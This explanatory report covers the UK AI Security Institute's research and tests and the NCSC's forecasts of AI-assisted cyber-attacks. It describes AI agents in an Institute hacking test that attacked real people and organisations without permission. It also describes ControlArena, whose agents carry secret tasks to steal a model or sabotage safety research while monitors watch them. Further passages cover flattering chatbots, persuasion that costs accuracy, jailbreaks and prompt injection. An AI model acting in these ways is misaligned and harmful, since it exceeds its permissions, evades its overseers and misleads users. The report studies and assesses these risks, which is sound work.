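This produced 20,088 differently configured tests. An AI grader scored every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured how ready the material was to use in a crime, and "information access" measured how much the response improved on an ordinary web search. A score of 1 meant a refusal, 2 meant only generic information, and 4 meant usable material or detailed guidance.

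| Share of responses | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| All models, scoring 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| "Uncensored" models, scoring 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

"Uncensored" models, which are open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards, produced usable material about four times as often as the average model. Splitting a crime into innocent-looking requests also got more help than stating the purpose or using a standard jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), but the help was still limited. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals.

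The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the paper for general readers, attributes the high-scoring responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures do not support so strong a claim. On information access, the uncensored models scored only slightly above the average for all 14 models. Unless they made up most of the sample, other models must also have given a good deal of detailed guidance.

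The low overall scores also offer little reassurance about fraud in late 2026. The study covered only text, whereas many newer scams use cloned voices or faked video. The requests were fixed in advance, so the simulated criminal could not follow up a promising answer as a real one would. The study relied on experts to judge what a web search could find instead of having people search, although the 2025 agenda had proposed a comparison with human participants. On actionability, the AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts somewhat less than they agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and the tested models were probably of a similar age.

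#### Images of child sexual abuse

The team ran into a legal obstacle in its other main line of work. British law banned making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI, and made no exception for research. A developer that tested its own model's safeguards by asking for such an image might therefore commit a serious crime, so companies had to rely on indirect tests.

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) describes an exception that ministers proposed in November 2025. The government would authorise selected AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under strict conditions. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers cited the foundation's figures, in which reports of AI-made abuse material rose from 199 in the first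 ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but a larger share showed the most severe abuse.

The exception became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. According to the factsheet on child sexual abuse material in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act lets the Secretary of State permit testing under a power known as the Technology Testing Defence. It also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to make abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government wanted to be able to prosecute authorised testers who seriously broke the safety conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

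Even after royal assent, ministers must authorise testers and set the conditions before testing can begin, and only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The Institute says it helped shape this law and would work with the Home Office on the rules for testing. In December 2025 it published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child-safety organisation. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes the protocol as practical steps that developers and model-hosting websites can take, such as controlling access and monitoring for misuse. Developers do not have to follow the protocol, which Thorn (2025) calls a "roadmap". The Institute acknowledges the larger problem that testing a model before release cannot stop offenders from altering an open-weight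 model and running it on their own computers.

The criminal misuse team has therefore done the work Kyle said it would do on the two crimes he named. It has published one substantial experiment, and its clearest effect so far has been on the law.

### Alignment and control

Much of the 2025 agenda is alignment research, including work on systems far more capable than any now in use. The Institute wrote that there was no known reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards and causing harm, so it wanted to learn how to build systems that would not try to.

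It chose to begin with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide its other faults. Its researchers draft "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and look for steps they cannot yet justify. They also seek "asymptotic guarantees", mathematical proofs that a property such as honesty must hold if training has run to completion, meaning that the system has settled on its best strategy. The Institute planned to study by experiment whether real training ever gets that far.

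One method it examined is debate, in which AI systems argue a question in front of a judge who could not easily answer it alone. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth. A known problem is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent impossibly long to find. This work is closer to theoretical computer science than to policing or defence.

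The Institute's funding for alignment research suggests that it took the subject seriously. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million, part of which comes from outside the Institute. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, ministers describe the project as a way to understand unintended autonomous behaviour and possible loss of control, which shows that they could easily fit it under the new name.

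Control research starts from the assumption that alignment may fail. In October 2025 the Institute released ControlArena, a software library for testing whether people can supervise an untrustworthy AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little direction). The library simulates the internal systems of an AI company. Researchers give an agent a legitimate programming job and a secret second task, such as stealing the company's model or sabotaging its safety research, then check whether the monitoring detects the secret task. By July 2026 the Institute was testing the monitors that leading companies use on their own agents.

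This work became much harder to distinguish from ordinary security in 2026. During one of the Institute's own hacking tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The Institute had to treat the incident as both a breach and a failure of alignment, and in October it published an inquiry into why the model involved, Mythos 5, had behaved as it did. An agent that breaks into somebody's computer on its own initiative plainly falls within a security institute's remit, though in 2025 loss of control had looked like the least natural fit for one.

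### Persuasion and harms to society

The Institute continued to study manipulation, which Kyle had not ruled out. Its human influence team runs experiments on whether AI can persuade or deceive people, and whether users become emotionally attached to chatbots in ways that others could exploit. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a "detective" tries to work out from conversation whether another player is lying about their gender. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people and found that most British respondents thought AI should say that it is not human and should not express emotions.

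The team's best-known work, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 December 2025. It reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers compared the opinions of people who had talked to a model with those of a control group, and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made.

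Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference, as did using a larger model, so a group without the largest models could still train a smaller one to persuade. Packing the conversation with information worked best, but the techniques that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The experiments probably overstate the effect of a propaganda campaign, because the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, whereas most voters would need some reason to start.

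Other studies had even less to do with crime or defence. In September 2025 the Institute published research on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In 2026 it looked at why models flatter their users and, in both text and speech and in five languages, whether they disclose that they are AI when asked.

Work on wider social harms also survived, in an altered form. In October 2024 the Institute had invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, which concerns the risks that arise as AI spreads through society. It announced 20 winners in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. The societal resilience team then began to track how people and businesses were using AI. Its later work includes an analysis of 177,000 software tools for AI agents. In February 2026 the Institute reported a pilot study of how far AI speeds up common office tasks, alongside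 a new government unit on the future of work.

Rachovitsa's observation that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts" therefore describes a real change of approach. The newer research is mostly about how society as a whole will cope with advanced AI, and less about who is treated unfairly by a particular system, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted someone to investigate.

### Biology and chemistry

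The government put chemical and biological weapons first in its list of dangers in 2025, but the AI Security Institute's blog hardly mentions them. The most likely reason is secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can and cannot do to help make such weapons would be useful to someone trying to make them. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which brought together two years of test results, reported rapid improvement in every area it covered.

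On 26 October 2026 the Institute published two studies of how well certain protections work. One concerned open-weight models that work with proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A developer can try to make such a model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. The Institute found that this was effective and left the model's other abilities largely intact, but that further training by a user might undo it. Safeguards on open-weight chatbots have the same weakness.

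The other study examined whether AI coding agents could rebuild a specialised biological tool from limited published information. Some scientists describe risky tools in papers but restrict access to the tools themselves. If an agent can recreate a tool from the paper, restricting access gives much less protection. A team studying only biology or only programming could easily miss this risk.

### Money, staff and access to models

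The Institute has grown under both names, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. It has described its resources as £66 million a year in funding, more than £15 million for outside grants, and priority use of public computing equipment worth over £1.5 billion.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers then promised the Institute an additional £120 million in the October 2026 budget package, which the Treasury promoted in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The increase equals nearly two years' funding at the existing rate. A further £100 million was for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The newspaper linked the package to worries about cyber risks and to the security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. If that link is correct, events in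 2026 increased the Institute's budget more than its change of name had.

Its leadership changed at about the same time. In mid-2026 Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, was still interim director. His background fits the closer ties with national security that Kyle had promised. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist, and Ian Hogarth remained chair. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By 30 November de Zoete and Burnikell were signing letters as the Institute's directors.

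The Institute says it gets leading models before release and has privileged access to how some companies develop them, all through voluntary agreements. Its main published arrangements since the renaming are these:

| Company | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Described September 2025 | Continuing work to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | A new research memorandum that extends an existing partnership |
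| ElevenLabs | February 2026 | Security and social effects of AI voices |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards; societal resilience |

Two of the four arrangements explicitly cover effects on society, although the companies could presumably have insisted on a narrower subject. Access to open-weight models is simpler because the Institute can download them without permission. In July 2026 it published assessments of the hacking abilities of several Chinese open-weight models, including a joint study of Kimi K3 with the Institute's American counterpart, although Kyle had said in Munich that the government could not discuss such results publicly.

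## The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts of 2024 and 2025

While the Institute tested AI models' capabilities, the NCSC forecast how hackers would use them. It published one assessment in January 2024, covering the next two years, and another in May 2025, covering the period to 2027. A third, from November 2026, extends to 2028. In the first, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly by making it easier to deceive people. In the second, it expected the most important development to be in finding and exploiting software flaws. It also judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027.

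### The uplift table of January 2024

The NCSC's main judgement in its first assessment was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber-attacks over the next two years. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary" in a press release that day. The NCSC expected attackers to get better at what they already did, and some to gain much more than others. It divided attackers into three classes and rated the uplift each would get at five points in an attack.

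| Part of the attack | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised criminals | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
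| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's scale places plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift" and below only "significant uplift". The NCSC did not say how large a gain each rating stood for. The ratings measure how much an attacker improves, so a novice with significant uplift may still be far less dangerous than a state hacker with hardly any.

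Social engineering has the highest ratings because AI removes the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. A model can also hold a convincing conversation with the victim or write a document designed to get the victim to open it. The NCSC thought that by 2025 everyone would find it difficult to tell whether an email or password-reset request was genuine, however much they knew about security. Criminals would not need to build their own AI for this, since public models were already good enough for simple operations.

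The NCSC also expected all three classes of attacker to get better at using stolen data. Intruders often copy more than they can read, and a model can summarise it and pick out what is valuable. The NCSC expected this to make attacks more harmful. It also predicted that attackers would train models on the data they had stolen and use the improved models to steal more.

AI would help least with lateral movement, the step from the first machine to the rest of the network. Taken with the high ratings for phishing, this implies that novices would break into many more devices and accounts, but that AI would not help them get any further once inside.

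The ratings for tools are the hardest to interpret, because "realistic possibility of uplift" gives the probability of a gain but not its size. The NCSC had in mind malware that could evade existing security filters, which a model might learn to write if trained on enough high-quality exploits. It judged that there was a realistic possibility (about 40% to just under 50%) that highly capable states had enough malware to train such a model. TNW's headline, *States could already produce AI malware that evades cybersecurity defences, experts warn* (2024), overstates that judgement, because a state that has the training material may not have built a working model. The article itself explained what "realistic possibility" meant.

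The other two ratings in that row are hard to reconcile with the NCSC's own text on whether AI would help amateurs write malicious code. The table shows novices gaining more from AI-made tools than organised criminals do, but the NCSC wrote in the text that any limited gain in malware, exploits and lateral movement would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. The table may refer to simple tools that novices previously lacked and the text to more advanced ones, but the NCSC did not draw that distinction.

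The NCSC also thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, including novices who could not build their own. According to the National Crime Agency, some criminals had already started to offer generative AI as a service.

### The effect on ransomware

The NCSC argued that ransomware gangs need access to a network before they can encrypt or steal anything, that phishing is an important way of getting it, and that AI improves phishing. It therefore judged that AI was "likely" to contribute to the global ransomware threat. On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%.

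Much of that caution was missing from the publicity. In its press release, the NCSC wrote that easier access and better targeting "will contribute" to the ransomware threat, and it included ransomware among the attacks that AI would "almost certainly" increase. The Record's *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact* also reported that the NCSC was "almost certain" that ransomware would increase, but Pearson's (2024) Reuters report, *AI rise will lead to increase in cyberattacks, GCHQ warns*, kept the word "likely".

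Even a sharp rise in ransomware would have been poor evidence for the forecast, because attacks were already increasing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, recorded 874 ransomware attacks on British organisations in the first three quarters of 2023, compared with 739 in all of 2022, according to The Record. The NCSC did not say how much of any further increase it would attribute to AI.

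Better access may also make little difference to the gangs. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that ransomware groups already have plenty of potential victims because so many organisations are badly protected. When the group Cl0p exploited a flaw in the MOVEit software, it obtained data on more than a thousand victims at once and apparently had trouble managing them all. Better phishing emails are of little use to a gang in that position.

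Lyne and MacColl were responding to claims by security marketers and do not mention the NCSC. Their argument weakens the NCSC's reasoning about established gangs more than its reasoning about newcomers, who may still find it hard to get in. They think AI may help ransomware groups first by making stolen data easier to exploit. This supports another part of the 2024 assessment, which gave every class of attacker the same fairly high rating for that use.

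### The assumption of no breakthrough

For all its 2024 judgements, the NCSC assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the forecast period. It defined "transformative AI" as an advanced system that transforms society, such as artificial general intelligence. It told readers to keep the assumption under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect the development of malware and zero-day exploits.

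This assumption was a reasonable way to limit a short-term forecast, but it makes the probabilities conditional. The NCSC did not say how likely a breakthrough was, so readers could not work out the overall chance of, for example, a sudden increase in zero-day attacks. The threshold for a breakthrough was also very high. Models might become good at finding software flaws through a series of ordinary improvements, none of them transformative. The assumption would then still hold, but the low ratings for tools would be out of date.

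The NCSC's forecasts had different time limits. "Over the next two years" ran to January 2026, but the NCSC also used "to 2025" and, in one place, "the next eighteen months". Its judgement that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" covered only about eleven months.

The NCSC also expected AI to help defenders detect attacks and design more secure software. It wrote that this would offset the threat but said it did not yet know by how much. The uplift table covers only attackers, so it cannot show which side would gain more.

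### The judgements of May 2025

The second assessment came out on 7 May 2025, the first day of the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in Manchester. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, launched it with a speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth* (McFadden, 2025), in which he said the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment. Cyber-attacks had just hit the retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods, and he called the events of those weeks "a wake-up call for everyone". He blamed organised crime and did not suggest that AI had played a part.

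The table gives the main judgements with the NCSC's phrases and the corresponding ranges from the UK government's yardstick.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| The most significant development is AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
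| AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| AI improves the discovery and use of zero-days by skilled groups that can adapt or build models | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or do not change | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| A divide separates systems that keep pace from a large proportion that are more vulnerable | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
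| More states and other groups gain access to AI-enabled intrusion | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| The growing use of AI in the UK's technology gives attackers more to attack | Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |

The NCSC was almost certain that attackers were already using AI for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, social engineering, basic malware and sorting stolen data. Its near-certain forecast of more frequent and intense intrusions was largely that this use would continue, which gives little indication of how much worse the threat would become. Further down, the NCSC used a weaker phrase for almost the same outcome, writing that AI would "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". The extra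 doubt may concern the claim about novelty, but the wording does not make this clear.

**Finding and exploiting flaws.** The NCSC expected a wide range of attackers to use AI against known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It expected zero-days to remain limited to skilled groups that could fine-tune a model (train an existing one further for a special purpose) or build their own. Faster exploitation would highly likely increase the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. Poorly protected operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, was at particular risk.

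The NCSC saw only a "remote chance", at most about 5%, that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it considered a divide between those with it and those without almost certain. The logic is sound, but the forecast was safe, since hardly any security measure reaches everyone within two years. Estimating how many organisations would fall behind, or which ones, would have been more useful. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* pointed out that the NCSC had not said which businesses were most likely to suffer, only that "a large proportion" would be more vulnerable.

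The NCSC judged that critical systems had a slightly less than even chance of becoming more vulnerable if defences lagged or stayed the same. It gave no probability for that condition, so the overall risk to those systems is unknown.

**Wider access to tools.** In 2025, the NCSC judged that companies selling hacking services would almost certainly add AI to their products. It thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards of available models and of commercial penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to practise attacks on their own networks, and then sell the results as a service. As in 2024, it expected novices to improve from a low base, but this time it specified opportunistic information gathering and disruption. It also thought that the release of capable open-source models "likely" made similar models easier to build, for defence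 as well as attack.

The NCSC forecast attacks on AI systems, which organisations were connecting to their data, internal systems and sometimes industrial equipment. It wrote that attackers could already get into those wider systems through prompt injection, ordinary software flaws and attacks on suppliers, and that hostile groups would almost certainly exploit this. Weak encryption and badly managed passwords would make these attacks easier.

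The NCSC also warned that developers might put speed ahead of adequate security. *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, the press release for the assessment, says they "will almost certainly" do so. The assessment itself says only that "there is a risk" of this. That phrase is not on the yardstick, so the press office gave a probability of at least 95% to a warning that had none.

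### The race between patching and exploitation

Once a software maker discloses a flaw, the software's users try to install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and issues the fix on day 0, and a firm installs it on day 14. If attackers first exploit the flaw on day 5, the firm is exposed for 9 days. If AI helps them exploit it on day 1, the firm is exposed for 13 days, although it still installs the fix on day 14. To get back to 9 days, it would have to install the fix by day 10.

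The same calculation gives very different results for faster and slower firms. These figures are also illustrative.

| Firm installs the fix on | Days exposed if exploitation starts on day 5 | Days exposed if it starts on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Day 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Day 120 | 115 | 119 |

Faster exploitation harms careful organisations too, including some that would have expected to be on the safer side of the divide. The quickest firm used to finish patching before attacks began and no longer does. The slowest firm's period of exposure is hardly longer, because it was already exposed for months. However, the NCSC also predicted that AI would increase the number of attacks on systems without fixes, which would make each day of that exposure more dangerous.

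In 2024 the NCSC had already said that the time between a fix's release and the flaw's exploitation was shrinking, and that AI was highly likely to make it harder for defenders to keep up. It then stressed reconnaissance, because AI would help attackers find vulnerable machines more quickly and precisely. By 2025 it also expected AI to help them exploit the flaws. It did not say how many days the gap had been or might become. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency had reported in 2023 that exploits usually circulated within a week of a fix, so "days" was not obviously a large change.

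### Fully automated attacks

The NCSC's 2025 assessment rated it "unlikely to 2027" that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks, in which AI would carry out every stage without a person directing it. This judgement is easy to overlook because it appears deep in the assessment and is missing from the list of key judgements at the top, the press release and McFadden's speech.

"Unlikely" meant that the NCSC put the chance of somebody developing such attacks within the period at about 25% to 35%. It could have used "highly unlikely" or "remote chance" if it had thought the chance much smaller. Hospitals and power companies routinely prepare for events much less probable than three in ten, so the judgement gave them no good reason to put off preparing for such attacks.

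The next sentence of the assessment makes misreading more likely, because the NCSC wrote without any probability phrase that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Taken literally, that rules out an outcome the NCSC had just given a substantial chance. It makes more sense as a description of the more probable outcome.

The forecast also depends on how its terms are read. A program that tries stolen passwords on thousands of websites may be fully automated, but few people would call it advanced. An AI agent might do nearly all the work of a sophisticated intrusion and still not be "fully automated" because a person chose the target or approved a few steps, so the forecast could remain correct even as people did less and less of the work. But the NCSC wrote of the "development" of such attacks, so a secret demonstration by a foreign intelligence agency might count, and the public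 would probably never hear of it. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "to 2027" could include that year or stop at its beginning.

The NCSC did expect a great deal of partial automation. By 2027 skilled attackers would "highly likely" be using it to avoid detection and work on a larger scale. They would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating individual tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or rapidly altering malware so that defenders did not recognise it. This mix of human and automated work would highly likely make attacks harder to identify, track and stop unless AI for defence also improved. An overstretched security team may notice little difference between a fully automated attack and one that involves a few human decisions.

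### How the two assessments differ

| | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | Two years, often given as "to 2025" | To 2027 |
| **Most prominent use of AI** | Social engineering | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| **Uplift by class of attacker and stage of attack** | 15 ratings in a table | No equivalent table |
| **Ransomware** | AI "likely" to contribute | Not mentioned |
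| **Attacks on AI systems** | Excluded | Included among the key judgements |
| **Breakthroughs and surprises** | Assumes no significant breakthrough in transformative AI | "Technical surprise is likely" |
| **AI for defence** | Will offset the threat to an unknown extent | Only a remote chance that everyone has it by 2027 |

The change from deceiving people to exploiting software affects which defences an organisation needs. If phishing is the main danger, it might spend more on staff training and on logins that a stolen password cannot unlock, whereas protecting against software flaws requires it to know what software it runs and fix it quickly. In 2025 the NCSC mentioned social engineering only briefly, but it did not withdraw its earlier warning.

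In 2024 the NCSC had rated the uplift in tools as minimal for organised criminals and uncertain for the best state hackers. The later forecast does not necessarily contradict this, because it covers a later period and AI was improving quickly. But the NCSC did not explain why its view had changed. It wrote that the new assessment "builds on" the old one without indicating which judgements it had revised, although under PHIA's standards, analysts should say when a key judgement departs from earlier ones. Nor did it explain why the new assessment omitted ransomware, even though McFadden was talking about gangs extorting British businesses on the day it appeared.

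The most important improvement in the 2025 forecast is its treatment of surprise. The NCSC had set aside the possibility of a major breakthrough in 2024, but in 2025 it warned that technical surprise was "likely". Such a surprise need not involve transformative AI and could help either attackers or defenders, but readers at least knew that the forecast might turn out wrong. The low probability given to fully automated attacks looks especially fragile, because one unexpected advance in AI agents could make them possible. It would take a much stranger development to reduce the number of attacks.

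Other parts of the forecasts hardly changed. In both years the NCSC expected familiar methods of attack to improve. It thought the most capable states could make the best use of advanced AI because they had the money, expertise and training data. In 2025 it still expected most other groups to use or adapt models built by others.

### What the forecasts leave out

Neither assessment covers influence operations, although these are one of the more obvious uses of AI that writes fluently. The NCSC had covered AI-made disinformation and deepfakes separately in its 2023 annual review. In the speech that launched the 2025 assessment, McFadden spoke about Russian disinformation and promised £1 million to help Moldova protect its election from Russian cyber-attacks. Both assessments also leave out fraud and child sexual abuse, so readers who took them as a guide to all AI-assisted crime would have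 underestimated it. James Babbage of the National Crime Agency said in the 2024 press release that AI was particularly likely to affect these two crimes.

A more serious weakness is the lack of numbers. The NCSC forecast increases in "volume", "impact", "frequency" and "intensity" but did not say from what level, by how much or how it would measure them. McFadden said the NCSC had received almost 2,000 reports of cyber-attacks in the previous year, of which 90 were significant and 12 were in the most severe group, three times as many as the year before. The assessment includes none of these figures, though they would not show how many of the attackers had used AI.

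In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a poor test because attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as higher ransoms, a war or the discovery of a flaw in popular software. By late 2024 the NCSC said that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. Without a baseline, outsiders could not tell whether the forecast had come true or the NCSC had simply restated it.

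*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows what a more measurable forecast might look like. It estimates "volume uplift", the number of attacks that AI-using attackers carry out in a year relative to a baseline. A volume uplift of 1.5 would mean 50% more attacks. The models generally predicted an increase, but they predicted a decrease in one espionage scenario with the most advanced AI. The NCSC's general statements about volume do not account for such differences. These estimates still depend on the modellers' assumptions, and the researchers found no simple equation for whether AI would let attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims.

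The public versions of both forecasts also cite no sources, although PHIA's standards call for fully referenced assessments. Readers therefore cannot tell which judgements come from watching foreign hackers and which from general reasoning about technology. This matters most for claims about states, such as the judgement that there was a realistic possibility some had enough malware to train a model, because outsiders have little other evidence on the subject.

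### How outsiders received them

Specialists disagreed about the first assessment from the start. In TechFinitive's *UK law enforcement agency issues warning about AI-aided ransomware*, Ilia Kolochenko thought people overestimated AI's effect on cybercrime, while Jake Moore of the security company ESET expected more attacks. The article reported that AI would "go way beyond" social engineering within a year or two, whereas the NCSC had expected more advanced uses to remain limited to well-resourced groups.

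By the time of the second assessment, ISMS.online, the website of a compliance software company, was reporting that many of the NCSC's predictions in the first had come true, but it offered no comparison to support this. Andy James, who runs a security services firm, told the site that organisations do not really know whether their protections are adequate. Ruth Wandhöfer of the Cyber Security and Business Resilience Policy Centre predicted that AI agents would soon become targets themselves and recommended replacing some conventional security products with AI-powered threat intelligence. Companies that sell security have an interest in alarming forecasts, so their approval is weak evidence that the NCSC was right.

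Tom Johansmeyer was more sceptical in RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025). He compared fear of AI-enabled attacks with earlier predictions of "cyber war", which he thought had spread for decades without much evidence. He was also suspicious of writers' frequent use of "could", "may" and "possibility", since people who have evidence need such words less. Johansmeyer did not mention the NCSC, and his complaint applies to it only in part. The yardstick gives the NCSC's phrases definite meanings, and the NCSC predicted more of the same kinds of attack rather than a catastrophe. But his demand for evidence is fair, and the public versions of the forecasts do not meet it.

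Researchers began to use the forecasts as evidence. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeats the NCSC's judgement that AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective and efficient, and describes this as "95-100% confidence". The range is about right, but it is a probability rather than a confidence rating. The update also leaves out the qualification that AI would improve only "elements" of an intrusion.

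*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) also draws on the NCSC, among other sources, for its forecast for 2026 to 2028. It concludes that many petty criminals will buy services that package the necessary hacking skills, much as the NCSC had predicted, but that AI will not turn every one of them into an expert hacker. Later forecasts that rely partly on the NCSC's judgements cannot independently confirm them.

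## How the Institute tests AI models for hacking ability

The Institute's hacking tests are better evidence about the NCSC's forecasts than later reports that quote those forecasts, because the tests do not rely on the NCSC's judgements. But they measure what a model can do in tests, not how often criminals will use it.

The tests have become harder as models have improved. In 2023 staff mostly asked models questions in a chat. They then moved to tasks that test a single skill, and later to full attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In spring 2024 the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that its designers had tried to secure.

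### Single-skill tasks

The single-skill tasks include "capture-the-flag" challenges, a format familiar from hacking competitions. The model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Success is easy to judge because the model either produces the flag or does not.

The full set has 96 tasks, covering finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). For comparisons with older models, the Institute uses 70 of the tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, sorts these 70 by the experience a person would typically need to complete them.

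| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model usually gets five attempts at each task. The Institute also limits the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In the April 2026 results, the limit was 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and 50 million at the two higher ones. A model's score at each level is its average success rate.

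No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these tasks. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at the end of that month, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4.

The gap between Mythos Preview's two scores is larger than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so the comparison is weak evidence that either model was better at hacking. Scores at this level are also sensitive to individual tasks, since a model that always solves one more expert task in the 70-task set gains 12.5 percentage points. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over its predecessor is harder to attribute to chance.

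The Institute sometimes compares a model's speed with a person's. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes 22 seconds, whereas a human expert might need about 12 hours, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. The model was therefore roughly 70 times as fast, but this ratio rests on a single task and an estimate of human time, so it should not be applied to hacking in general.

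These tasks also leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. The target is known to have a weakness, and finding it completes the task. A real intruder may follow many false leads and has to use what they learn on one machine to reach the next.

### How a cyber range test runs

In a range test, the Institute gives an AI agent a goal to pursue without human help, such as obtaining protected data. The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company, was the first range on which any model completed the whole attack. It has about 20 machines in four sections of a network, and the agent starts with access to that network. The designers planted a series of weaknesses that lead from the starting point to the goal.

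*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent tries to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The agent works in a loop, reasoning about what to do, using a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. It has standard security-testing software and some more specialised tools, all on virtual machines. A long attempt produces more text than the model can consider at once, so the system condenses the earlier text as it goes.

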